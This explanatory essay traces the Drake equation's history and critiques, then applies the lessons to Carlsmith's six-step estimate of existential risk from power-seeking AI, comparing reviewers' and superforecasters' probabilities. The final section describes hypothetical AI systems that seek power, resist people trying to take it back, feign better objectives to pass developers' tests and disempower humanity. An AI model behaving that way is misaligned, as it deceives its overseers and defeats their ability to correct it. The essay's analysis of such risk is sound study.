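# The Drake equation and the multiplying of speculative factors

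## The Drake equation and its first numbers

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilizations in the Milky Way send out signals that astronomers on Earth could detect. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 for a small scientific meeting on the subject. It multiplies seven factors, ranging from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilization stays detectable. In 1961, astronomers had measured only one of these factors and guessed the other six.

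Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe often take the same form as the Drake equation. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, listed a series of steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. The equation's history is relevant to these estimates because people have been multiplying guesses about other civilizations for more than sixty years, long enough to find out where the method misleads.

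### The meeting at Green Bank

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) was then about two years old. In September 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that radio telescopes had become sensitive enough to pick up transmissions from the planets of other stars. Drake had come up with the same idea independently at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. In the spring of 1960 he pointed an 85-foot telescope there at two nearby Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. The experiment, called Project Ozma, ran for about 150 hours and found no extraterrestrial signals, only one false alarm from a source on Earth.

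In the summer of 1961, J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Frank Drake. Drake (2010) recalls in *The Origin of the Drake Equation* that Pearman wanted to hold a meeting on the research potential of searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), and wanted Drake's help with the place and the guest list. They could name only ten people, including themselves, who were thinking about the problem. According to Billings (2013) in *The Alien Life Summit*, an excerpt from a book on the search for life, the practical question was whether SETI had any reasonable chance of detecting anyone.

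Otto Struve, the observatory's director, hosted the meeting. Morrison attended, as did Carl Sagan, then a 27-year-old astronomer with an unusual knowledge of biology. The chemist Melvin Calvin learned during the meeting that he had won the Nobel Prize. Other guests included John Lilly, who studied dolphin intelligence; Su-Shu Huang, who had worked with Struve on which stars might support habitable planets; and Barney Oliver and Dana Atchley, from the electronics industry. The number of attendees is uncertain. *The Order of the Dolphin*, a history of the guest list, gives ten scientists; *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (Sagan, 1963) lists eleven, including Cocconi; and Drake later remembered twelve.

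Drake had to set the agenda because there was no one else to do it. He asked himself what one would need to know to discover life in space and wrote the points down as they occurred to him. He tried to rank them, but they all seemed equally important. He then noticed that multiplying them together gave the number of detectable civilizations. On 1 November 1961 he wrote the formula on a blackboard and explained it factor by factor. The formula also served as a timetable, a plan Drake describes in *Reflections on the Equation* (2013) as "seven topics, seven sessions".

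### The seven factors

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at a given time. The table defines the other letters and gives the lowest and highest values that writers usually quote for the 1961 meeting.

| Factor | Meaning | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 | 1 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | 0.2 | 0.5 |
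| ne | Number of planets fit for life, per star with planets | 1 | 5 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life begins | 1 | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | 1 | 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those on which a civilization able to communicate between stars develops | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| L | Years for which such a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |

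The first six factors multiply to give the number of new detectable civilizations that appear each year. Multiplying this rate by L gives the number that are detectable at any one time. Similarly, a hospital that admits ten patients a day, each for five days, has fifty patients on a typical day. The calculation requires a steady state, with arrivals and departures in balance over a long period.

Each fraction after fp depends on what came before it, which makes it a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose one job applicant in ten gets an interview, and half of those interviewed get the job. The half is conditional on the interview, so an applicant's chance of getting the job is one-tenth times one-half, or one in twenty. Multiplying this by one-tenth again would count the interview twice and give one in two hundred.

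The same mistake is easy to make with fi and fc. In *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, a 2011 anniversary interview, Drake mentions dolphins, which are intelligent but could never build a transmitter. An estimator can exclude such creatures at fi or at fc, but not at both.

Drake regarded his seven topics as "utterly independent" of one another, but Sagan partly disagreed. He thought that a civilization with many neighbours sending messages would be unlikely to stop communicating, and he cited a suggestion by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner that the first messages between stars would contain advice on how to avoid self-destruction. In either case L would be longer where N is larger, so no one could determine L without already knowing something about N.

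### From 20 to 50 million

Multiplying the lowest values gives

N = 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20

and multiplying the highest gives

N = 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 100,000,000 = 50,000,000.

The two results differ by a factor of 2.5 million, which is more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of this spread comes from the range for L, which contributes a factor of 100,000. The ranges for fp, ne and fc contribute factors of 2.5, 5 and 2, which multiply to 25.

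These figures may not be fully reliable as history. The SETI Institute, a research organization where Drake later worked, notes that the conference produced no official estimates for the terms. Sagan, writing within about a year of the meeting, gave 10,000 as the low end of its conclusions for N. The figure of 20 comes from multiplying all the lowest guesses together, and there is no sign that anyone at the meeting believed it.

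Astronomers had measured only one factor, the rate of star formation, from counts of stars. Even so, its value depended on which stars they counted. Nadia Drake (2021), in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, gives roughly one a year for Sun-like stars. Sagan divided the hundred billion known stars in the galaxy by its age of ten billion years and got ten a year.

Astronomers knew of only one planetary system, their own, but they had indirect evidence for fp. Hot, massive stars spin fast and stars like the Sun spin slowly, which suggested that something had taken away the slower stars' rotation, and orbiting planets were a good candidate. Sagan used this argument when he set fp at about 1. To estimate ne, he counted at least two planets in the solar system favourable to the origin of life, Earth and Mars. He then halved the number because about half of all stars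 belong to double or multiple systems, whose planets might have orbits too erratic for life.

The biological factors rested on much less evidence. For fl, Sagan argued that self-replicating molecules were bound to form on a young planet, given its physics and chemistry, and that life on Earth had arisen early. He admitted that fi was difficult to estimate and set it at one-tenth. He reasoned that intelligence is useful enough for natural selection to favour it, but that only one group of animals on Earth had combined it with the ability to handle tools, and only recently. For fc, the Green Bank group drew on human history. According to Billings, Morrison pointed out that civilizations in China, the Middle East and the Americas had arisen independently and developed along similar lines. But China had gunpowder, the compass and printing centuries before Europe and did not go through a scientific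 revolution of the European kind. The group settled on a value between one-tenth and one-fifth.

L did not have even one completed example to base an estimate on. Humans had been able to communicate between the stars for only a few years, and nobody knew how much longer that ability would last.

Drake has defended the equation against the charge that it is speculative by saying that every event in it has already happened at least once. That is true, but it shows only that none of the fractions is zero. A fraction could still be one in a billion, because anyone estimating it would be on a planet where the event had happened, however rare such planets were.

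### Why N came out as L

Drake writes that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1 when the participants put in their best estimates. If one detectable civilization appears each year and each lasts L years, at any moment there are about L of them, so N ≈ L. A lifetime of 500 years, for example, means about 500 civilizations.

The figure of 1 for the product of the first six factors is very approximate. The values in the table give a product between 0.02 and 0.5, which is entirely below 1. Using Sagan's rate of ten stars a year instead of one would raise the range to between 0.2 and 5, which includes 1, though Sagan's own six factors gave 0.1. Morrison said at the meeting that if civilizations lasted only a decade, there would probably be one in the galaxy at a time, which also implies a product near 0.1. The participants could treat such differences as small because L was uncertain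 by five orders of magnitude.

One weakness in this reasoning is that L dominates partly because the usual 1961 values for fl and fi are point estimates, with no range around them. Nobody had measured either factor, so the value of exactly 1 was a confident guess. If life begins on only one suitable planet in a million, N is about L divided by a million. A lifetime of 10,000 years then gives N = 0.01, which would mean the Earth is very probably alone in the galaxy.

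After discussing the other factors, the participants at Green Bank argued about how long civilizations survive. Morrison had worked on the atomic bomb and seen the first one explode. He noticed that humanity had acquired radio telescopes and the means to destroy itself at about the same time, and he feared that other societies would do the same. Sagan answered that some might reach stability and then last for hundreds of millions or even billions of years. In 1963 he assumed that at least a few per cent of civilizations survive that long, put the average lifetime at about ten million years, and arrived at an N of about a million.

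Drake chose 10,000 years for L, which gave about 10,000 civilizations. With about a hundred billion stars in the galaxy, a search would have to cover about ten million of them to find one. Billings thinks it was probably no coincidence that this made success difficult but not hopeless. He offers no evidence for this suspicion about motive beyond the number's convenience, but nothing in the astronomy of 1961 pointed to 10,000. When the meeting ended, Struve raised a glass to L and hoped it would turn out to be huge.

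### Averages with a few huge values

Drake later made a lecture exercise out of L. He asked everyone in the audience to write down an estimate, then had someone work out the average. In his illustration, 90 people out of 100 say 100 years, 9 say 2,000 years and one says a billion. The median is 100 years, but the mean is about ten million years, nearly all of it from one person's estimate.

In the 2011 interview he applied the same arithmetic to the civilizations themselves. If 99 per cent are detectable for 70 years and 1 per cent broadcast for a billion years out of altruism, the mean is again about ten million years. Drake called this result "strictly correct" but also "intuitively offensive", since it rests on one outlier that nobody has observed. He preferred the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, because it is much less affected by huge values. He said it gave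 10,000 years. With the numbers in his example it gives a little over 80, so the 10,000 must have come from other values.

The two exercises average different things. In the second, lifetimes differ from one civilization to the next, and the mean is the right average for L because a civilization that broadcasts for a billion years can be heard for that whole time. In the lecture room, the hundred slips of paper give a hundred opinions about one unknown number. If each is equally likely to be right, there is a 90 per cent chance that L is 100 years, a 9 per cent chance that it is 2,000 and a 1 per cent chance that it is a billion. These probabilities form a distribution, which gives how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is. The mean is still ten million years, but the mean alone does not show that, on the rule that N ≈ L, there is a 99 per cent chance that the galaxy holds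 2,000 civilizations or fewer.

### The Fermi paradox

No one has found a confirmed sign of another civilization, which is called the Fermi observation. Around 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. A civilization that spread from star to star, even with slow ships, could fill the galaxy in about a hundred million years, a small part of the galaxy's age, so the first one to try should have arrived long ago. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this absence and the expectation that civilizations are numerous, so it is only as strong as that expectation. Radio silence alone is weak evidence against Drake's estimate of 10,000 civilizations, since Project Ozma examined two stars and his estimate implied a search of ten million. The absence of visitors or visible engineering is harder to reconcile with his estimate, although the equation has no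 factor for travel between stars. Some explanations make civilizations short-lived, quiet or unwilling to travel. Others make one of the earlier factors very small. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the paradox largely disappears when probability distributions replace the point estimates.

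## How a meeting agenda came to be read as a calculation

People have used Frank Drake's formula to calculate a number of civilizations, and also as a list of seven things that scientists would have to learn before they could say how common detectable civilizations are. Drake recalled having both purposes, although later accounts often treat the list as his real purpose and the calculation as a misunderstanding. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 why he had written the equation, he answered that he wanted to understand what governs the number of civilizations "and to see if I could quantify that number". The equation then became the agenda for the Green Bank meeting.

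Similar calculations are older than radio astronomy. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of one year's research in the field, traces them at least to the astronomer Edward Maunder in 1913. Drake's version had a letter for each factor, so anyone could recalculate it with different values, and many people did.

### Numbers for a search

Astronomers who want money or telescope time for a search can use a value of N to estimate how many stars they would have to examine. Carl Sagan used it this way. In the abstract of his 1963 paper, *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, he called the factors "poorly known". In the next sentence he estimated that there were about a million civilizations, and he then placed the nearest one several hundred light-years away without a further caveat. In a later popular article, which the Ohio radio astronomy group NAAPO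 keeps online, Sagan wrote that "when we do the arithmetic" he and his colleagues got around a million. With perhaps 250 billion stars in the galaxy, that meant fewer than one star in 250,000 had an advanced civilization, so a search might need "a significant effort".

*Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1972) estimated that about two billion planets in the galaxy could support higher life. If life and intelligence form on all of them, and each has a single technological period of 100,000 years, there are 40,000 civilizations, with neighbours about 500 light-years apart. The abstract concludes that communication is still possible. The estimate of 40,000 assumes that fl, fi and fc all equal 1, and nobody had evidence for any of those values.

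Other writers took the result as a starting point. *Could we be the only advanced technological civilization in our Galaxy* (1978) said that the "Drake-Sagan formula" yields about a billion civilizations, a thousand times Sagan's own figure. The paper applied the reasoning of the Fermi paradox to this figure and suggested that the civilizations might be hiding, most likely in the asteroid belt. It also considered that civilizations might be very rare, and it brought in the asteroid belt only because multiplying the seven factors had given a large number.

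Discover's *Drake's Brave Guess*, an article about a new array of 42 radio dishes in California, presented the formula as giving the odds that the array would find anything. But N is the number of civilizations, not the probability of detecting one. The odds for a particular telescope also depend on how many stars it examines, at which frequencies, and how faint a signal it can pick up, none of which is a factor in the equation.

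### From 300 billion stars to 530,000 civilizations

Sagan also popularized a different form of the equation. In his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, he began with the number of stars in the galaxy instead of the rate at which they form, and ended with the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technological civilization instead of L in years. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025), which also reworks the equation, calls Sagan's a slightly different version.

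If stars form at a steady rate, the two versions agree. In 1963, Sagan used ten new stars a year and a lifetime of ten million years, which multiply to 100 million. The other version multiplies a hundred billion stars by one-thousandth (ten million years out of a planet's ten billion), which also gives 100 million. The remaining factors are the same in both.

Starting with the number of stars turns the equation into a process of elimination. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for his science fiction, built most of *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1979) on this process. He started with 300 billion stars, removed those without planetary systems to leave 280 billion, and kept adding requirements. About two-thirds of the way through the book, he reached his thirteenth figure, an estimate of 530,000 planets in the galaxy on which a technological civilization now exists. A starred review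 in Kirkus Reviews called the argument "an inexorable march of always scrutable logic".

The reviewer had a point, since a reader can follow every cut and disagree with it. But the first cut keeps 14 stars out of 15, and the later ones have to reduce what is left by a factor of more than half a million. Some of these later cuts depend on how often life, intelligence and technology arise, and in 1979 astronomers had not yet found a planet around another Sun-like star. Because each figure is a count of places in the galaxy, the reader may not notice that several of the reductions are guesses.

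### Why the product looks rigorous

The figure of 530,000 is also more exact than anything that went into it. Its two significant digits imply that the true number lies between about 525,000 and 535,000, a margin of one per cent. Asimov could not have known the fraction of planets with life to within a factor of ten, and an error in one factor changes the product by the same proportion, so even "about half a million" would have been too exact. A popular book on the website of the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, uses three digits, estimating that there is one planet suitable for a civilization for every 227,000 stars, or some 880,000 in all.

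The algebra adds to the impression. Newton's second law, F = ma, relates quantities that people can measure separately, so an experiment could show it to be false. Drake's equation can't be tested this way because, in a steady state, the product equals N by definition, whether the galaxy is crowded or empty. The formula's correctness therefore gives no support to the values someone puts into it. *Broadcasting but not receiving* (2009) makes the related objection that the equation combines astronomical, biological and social quantities for which there is no way to find a "right" value.

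Some of the factors now have good values. NASA's Kepler space telescope, which looked for the slight dimming of a star as a planet crosses in front of it, showed that stars have on average at least one planet each. According to Nadia Drake, about half of the planetary systems around Sun-like stars have at least one habitable planet. Such measurements make the equation look better supported but hardly reduce the uncertainty in N. Frank Drake told his daughter that the answer would be "only as good as the thing we knew the least about". If the range for ne covers a factor of 5 and the range for fl covers a factor of a million, together they cover a factor of 5 million. If better telescopes cut the range for ne to a factor of 2, the two would still cover a factor of 2 million.

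Data can even make a factor look measured when it is not. L is the length of time a civilization stays detectable across interstellar distances. The science writer Michael Shermer, in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, objects that L is the one factor for which history provides plenty of evidence. He compiled the durations of 60 civilizations, from Sumeria onwards, and got an average of about 420 years. But nobody around another star could have detected Sumeria, so his average may be accurate for how long states and cultures last, but it does not measure L.

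### The Nottingham estimate

Westby and Conselice (2020), of the University of Nottingham, reported in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life* that there should be at least 36 communicating civilizations in the galaxy. They assumed that Earth is typical. In the strictest version of this assumption, a civilization appears on every suitable planet when its star is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old, as happened here. The star must also contain at least as large a proportion of heavy elements as the Sun. The table shows the factors they multiplied.

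| Quantity | Value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in the galaxy | 250 billion | 100–400 billion | Published estimate |
| Share of stars aged 4.5 to 5.5 billion years | 0.015 | 0.012–0.018 | History of star formation |
| Share of stars with enough heavy elements | 0.50 | 0.34–0.75 | Surveys of stars |
| Rocky planets at a suitable temperature, per star | 0.19 | 0.10–0.39 | Kepler data |
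| Share of those planets that produce a communicating civilization | 1 | None | Assumption |
| Period in which the civilization can exist | 1 billion years | None | Assumption |
| Lifetime of a communicating civilization | 100 years | None | Assumption |

Multiplying the first five rows gives the number of planets that have a civilization at some time during the billion years. The chance that it exists now is 100 years divided by a billion. Therefore

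N = 250,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.50 × 0.19 × 1 × (100 ÷ 1,000,000,000) ≈ 36.

The paper's error bars are +175 and −32, so the range runs from 4 to 211. These limits match the product of all the lowest values in the table and the product of all the highest. The same method turns the 1961 figures into 20 and 50 million. The fifth row replaces fl, fi and fc, the most doubtful fractions in Drake's equation, with a value of exactly 1 and no range, so the whole width of the error bars comes from the astronomy. If only one suitable planet in a million produced a civilization, N would be 0.000036, far below the stated range.

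Westby and Conselice describe 36 as a lower limit because humans have used radio for about 100 years, so they take L to be at least that. But a century of human broadcasting sets a minimum for one civilization, not for the average of all of them. They also say their assumptions give an upper limit on the number of planets that form intelligent life, because they assume every suitable planet does. If 36 is low in one respect and high in another, it is not a limit in either direction. The result also depends heavily on the choice of 100 years. At 0.36 civilizations per year of lifetime, Drake's L of 10,000 years would give about 3,600.

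Westby and Conselice acknowledge much of this. They call the Drake equation "fundamentally an unsolvable equation" until someone finds life elsewhere, and they cite work arguing that life's early start on Earth does not show that life starts easily. They also give results for looser assumptions. The highest is 928 civilizations, with a range from 110 to 2,908, if civilizations can appear at any time after five billion years and around stars with far fewer heavy elements. In the discussion, they write that finding no civilization within about 7,000 light-years would mean either that civilizations are short-lived or that intelligent life does not automatically form on a suitable planet. Their error bars nevertheless leave out any uncertainty about this key assumption, because they are calculated as if intelligent life always forms on such planets.

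Sagan used his estimate of a million civilizations to argue for a search, but this count suggests that a search would probably fail. If 36 civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, the nearest would be up to about 17,000 light-years away, and the paper calls detection at that distance nearly impossible with present technology. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about biology and L.

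### What the critics object to

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick objected that the equation had produced results differing by eight orders of magnitude, the difference between ten civilizations and a billion. When competent people can use the same formula and disagree by that much, a single value of N mostly reflects the choices of whoever calculated it. The list of factors is still useful despite Dick's objection, because two people who disagree about N can go through it and find out which factor they disagree about.

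In a 1979 essay quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, the physicist Freeman Dyson rejected "as worthless" every attempt to calculate the frequency of intelligent life from theory, because nobody understood the chemistry by which life on Earth arose. His objection also applies only to the calculation, and it implies that the origin of life is the most important item on the list to learn about.

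The novelist Michael Crichton (2003) went much further in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He argued that nobody can know any of the factors or even estimate most of them, so people have to guess, and their guesses are "merely expressions of prejudice". The result can then be anything from "billions and billions" to zero, and he held that "an expression that can mean anything means nothing". He concluded that SETI is a religion rather than science, because science consists of testable hypotheses and no one can test the equation.

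Crichton's premise was too strong even in 2003, when astronomers had good estimates of star formation and had been finding planets around other stars for about a decade. His point about guesses is fair for fl, fi, fc and L, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a value of N. But his conclusion about SETI does not follow, because a radio search tests whether a detectable signal is arriving from a certain part of the sky at certain frequencies, and the people who run it need not believe any value of N. Crichton also conceded that untestable theories can have heuristic value, meaning they can help people work out what to investigate, and this is the main reason for using the equation as a list.

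The rest of Crichton's lecture extended the argument to nuclear winter, passive smoking and global warming. He wrote out the 1983 study of nuclear winter, which Sagan co-wrote, as a product of unknowable factors and called the resemblance to Drake's equation striking. But the resemblance was partly his own work, because the study had used a computer model of the climate and, as he acknowledged, had never expressed such an equation. Crooked Timber's *Science and pseudoscience*, a blog post on the lecture, called the reasoning that led from aliens to global warming "specious".

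### The equation as a list

Jill Tarter, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, defends the equation as "a great way to organize our ignorance". The history of the equation largely supports this modest claim. In 1961 fp and ne were questions on a blackboard, and astronomers have since answered the first and made good progress on the second. Space missions to Mars and to the icy moons of the outer planets may provide evidence about fl. Tarter also points out that L is the lifetime of whatever emits the signal, though many people take it to be the lifetime of a civilization. A transmitter could outlast its builders.

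An article in Scientific American defends the calculation with a stronger claim, that Drake "quantified our ignorance, and in doing so put bounds on it". The article is wrong about the bounds, because fl had no lower limit except zero, and so neither did N.

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, complains that people criticize the whole field of SETI by criticizing the equation, which Drake never intended to be precise. This answers Crichton, but it slightly understates Drake's own part in getting the equation read as a calculation. Sixty years later he was still giving 10,000, if playfully, as a likely value of N, and his car had a licence plate that stood for "N equals L".

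Most of these defences would not satisfy John Gertz, who thinks the list of factors is out of date. In *The Drake Equation at 60*, Gertz (2021) drops or redefines each factor in turn. Nearly all stars have planets, so fp no longer changes the result. The usual reading of ne focuses on Earth-like planets with surface water, although moons such as Europa and Enceladus have oceans under their ice. The factor fc counts only civilizations that are trying to communicate, so it leaves out those that astronomers might detect by their city lights or waste heat. Today's rate of star formation is also the wrong one to use, because the rate peaked about ten billion years ago. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, a critique from 2003, also describes the neglect of change over time as the equation's main shortcoming.

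A list can accommodate most of these points. Westby and Conselice, for example, accounted for the changing rate of star formation by using the ages of stars. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon argues that proposed improvements to the equation usually divide up the factors differently or change the question slightly. Gertz grants that the equation was an "extraordinarily useful heuristic" in the early days, but he believes it now tends to "hinder fresh thinking". His examples partly support this, since a researcher working through Drake's seven factors will not consider moons, waste heat or abandoned probes unless someone has already widened the definitions.

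Gertz's version ends with a single factor, the probability of detecting aliens each time a telescope points at a new patch of sky. He admits that nobody can calculate it. To reach it, he counts more than a trillion places in the solar system where life might have begun, treating every comet and pond as a separate chance, and reasons that life must arise around either nearly every star or almost none. He then assumes the first because "otherwise SETI would be a pointless endeavor". That may be a good reason to hope that life is common, but it is not evidence. Gertz has in effect set another unknown factor to 1, as Westby and Conselice did.

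He is more convincing when he says that estimates of N make no practical difference to astronomers, who have to examine the sky piece by piece whatever the number is. The Allen Telescope Array, the set of dishes whose odds Discover wanted to calculate from the formula, could cover the sky in about 14,000 pointings. At ten minutes each, that would take 97 days, and nobody would first need to decide how many civilizations there were or which stars were likely to have them.

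## Estimates of AI catastrophe built as a chain of steps

Astronomers can search the sky without agreeing on a value of N, but people who worry about AI have no comparable search to run. By the time anyone could observe AI systems taking control from humanity, it would probably be too late to stop them. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore needs some idea of the probability beforehand. One way is to list the events that would have to happen, estimate how likely each is, and multiply the probabilities.

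Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built such an estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization whose funding priorities depended partly on its beliefs about AI. He asked how likely AI systems were to permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically have.

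### Carlsmith's six steps

The estimate concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, a capable system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to acquire power and to resist people who tried to take it back.

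He calls the six steps premises and makes each one conditional on all the earlier ones. The last column of the table gives the running product.

| Step | Event by 2070, given the earlier steps | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
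| 4 | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line,

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

Most of Carlsmith's report is about steps 2 to 5. His 65 per cent for step 1 is a personal forecast of AI progress that he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He admits that he has not thought much about step 6.

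For step 2, Carlsmith expects planning and awareness of the wider world to be useful in many of the jobs people want AI to do. The remaining 20 per cent mainly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialized systems will do those jobs well enough. He found step 3 harder to estimate. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets. They can test it and restrict what it does, and they have reasons, such as liability, to avoid releasing something they don't trust. A system might pass their tests by pretending to have better objectives than it has, though he considers this a fairly specific behaviour and is unsure how common it would be.

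Carlsmith says that the probability of serious failures in step 4 goes up a lot once steps 2 and 3 are true. If there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and the dangerous ones are easier to build and still look attractive, somebody will probably use one. Carlsmith stops at 65 per cent because he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. Step 5 is lower because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human control.

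### Carlsmith's doubts about his own figure

Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would make it harder for people to disagree with him productively. In a 2025 post about his years at Open Philanthropy, he recalled that his team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning about AI and say where it went wrong, even if they did not trust the organization. A list of steps makes this easier because a reader can accept four of the numbers and dispute the other two.

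He also warned readers to put very little weight on the numbers. The steps are worded too vaguely for a betting market to settle, and when he put low and high values into all of them, the product ranged from about 0.1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He had two doubts about the story as a whole. Very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, which would make 5 per cent too high. Most of the people he talked to about the subject were also friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

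There are also reasons to think that 5 per cent is too low. The product is the probability that all six events happen, but an AI system could cause a catastrophe without all six. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would add a percentage point or two for routes that the steps miss. The estimate excludes catastrophes that do not involve AI systems seeking power, such as one in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

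Adding steps can also lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call anything 95 per cent likely and so each further step tends to reduce it. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's report that Stephen McAleese helped to edit, includes a simulation that drew all six probabilities at random between 10 and 90 per cent. The products averaged between 1 and 2 per cent. Random numbers can therefore produce what looks like a considered judgement that the risk is small.

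Carlsmith knew of this problem and answered that a shorter list has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things need to happen. As a check, he reworked the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He also restated the three steps as ways for things to go well and got a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. He acknowledges that the agreement is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps and had tried to make his answers consistent.

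By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note announcing this gives no new values for the individual steps, but fairly small increases could account for the change. Raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40 per cent to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent doubles the product. In the 2025 post explaining his move to the AI company Anthropic, he still put the probability that AI would destroy or disempower humanity in double digits, though as an overall judgement rather than a new set of values for the six steps.

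### Other people's numbers for the same steps

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report and give their own probabilities, and it published twelve of the responses. The twelve reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and a computer scientist. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used three steps instead of six. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, a wider spread than in the Green Bank figures, which ran from 20 civilizations to 50 million. Most of the spread comes from two reviewers whose totals were below a thousandth of a per cent. The other ten gave 0.4 per cent or more, and the median of all twelve was a little under 3 per cent.

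A second group consisted of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited them, and Open Philanthropy paid for most of the project. The published list includes at least ten AI experts and at least eight non-experts. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians. The table compares them with Carlsmith's own numbers and those of three reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI; the philosopher David Wallace; and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

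| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 25% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | No answer | 70% | 40% |
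| Overall | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for steps 2, 3 and 4. On each of the other three steps, his number was between about two-fifths and a half of Carlsmith's. These fairly small differences multiply to a factor of ten.

Wallace and the engineer reached the same total for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070 but thought serious failures would be almost certain if the first three steps came true. The engineer expected the systems to arrive and people to prevent the failures. If APS systems proved feasible, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 per cent, while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent. The best argument for publishing the steps is that readers couldn't see these differences from the totals alone.

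Some overall estimates were not the product of the individual steps, which Open Philanthropy's table allowed. The steps given by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, did get his total of 30 per cent by multiplying the steps. However, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he objected that the steps focus on whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when he thought they should focus on whether it will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He suspected that the steps' framing lowers everybody's estimates.

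People outside the review process have also assigned probabilities to the steps. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, did so before looking at Carlsmith's values and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5 per cent tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The summary that contains the random simulation uses 75, 90, 55, 85, 50 and 90 per cent, which multiply to about 14 per cent.

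### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The superforecasters' final figure of 1 per cent is lower than Carlsmith's, but they were more worried than he was on the first three steps. Their medians for those steps multiply to 42 per cent, against his 21. After step 4 the products are about 10 per cent for the superforecasters and 13.5 per cent for Carlsmith, so they roughly agreed about the chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars' worth of damage by 2070.

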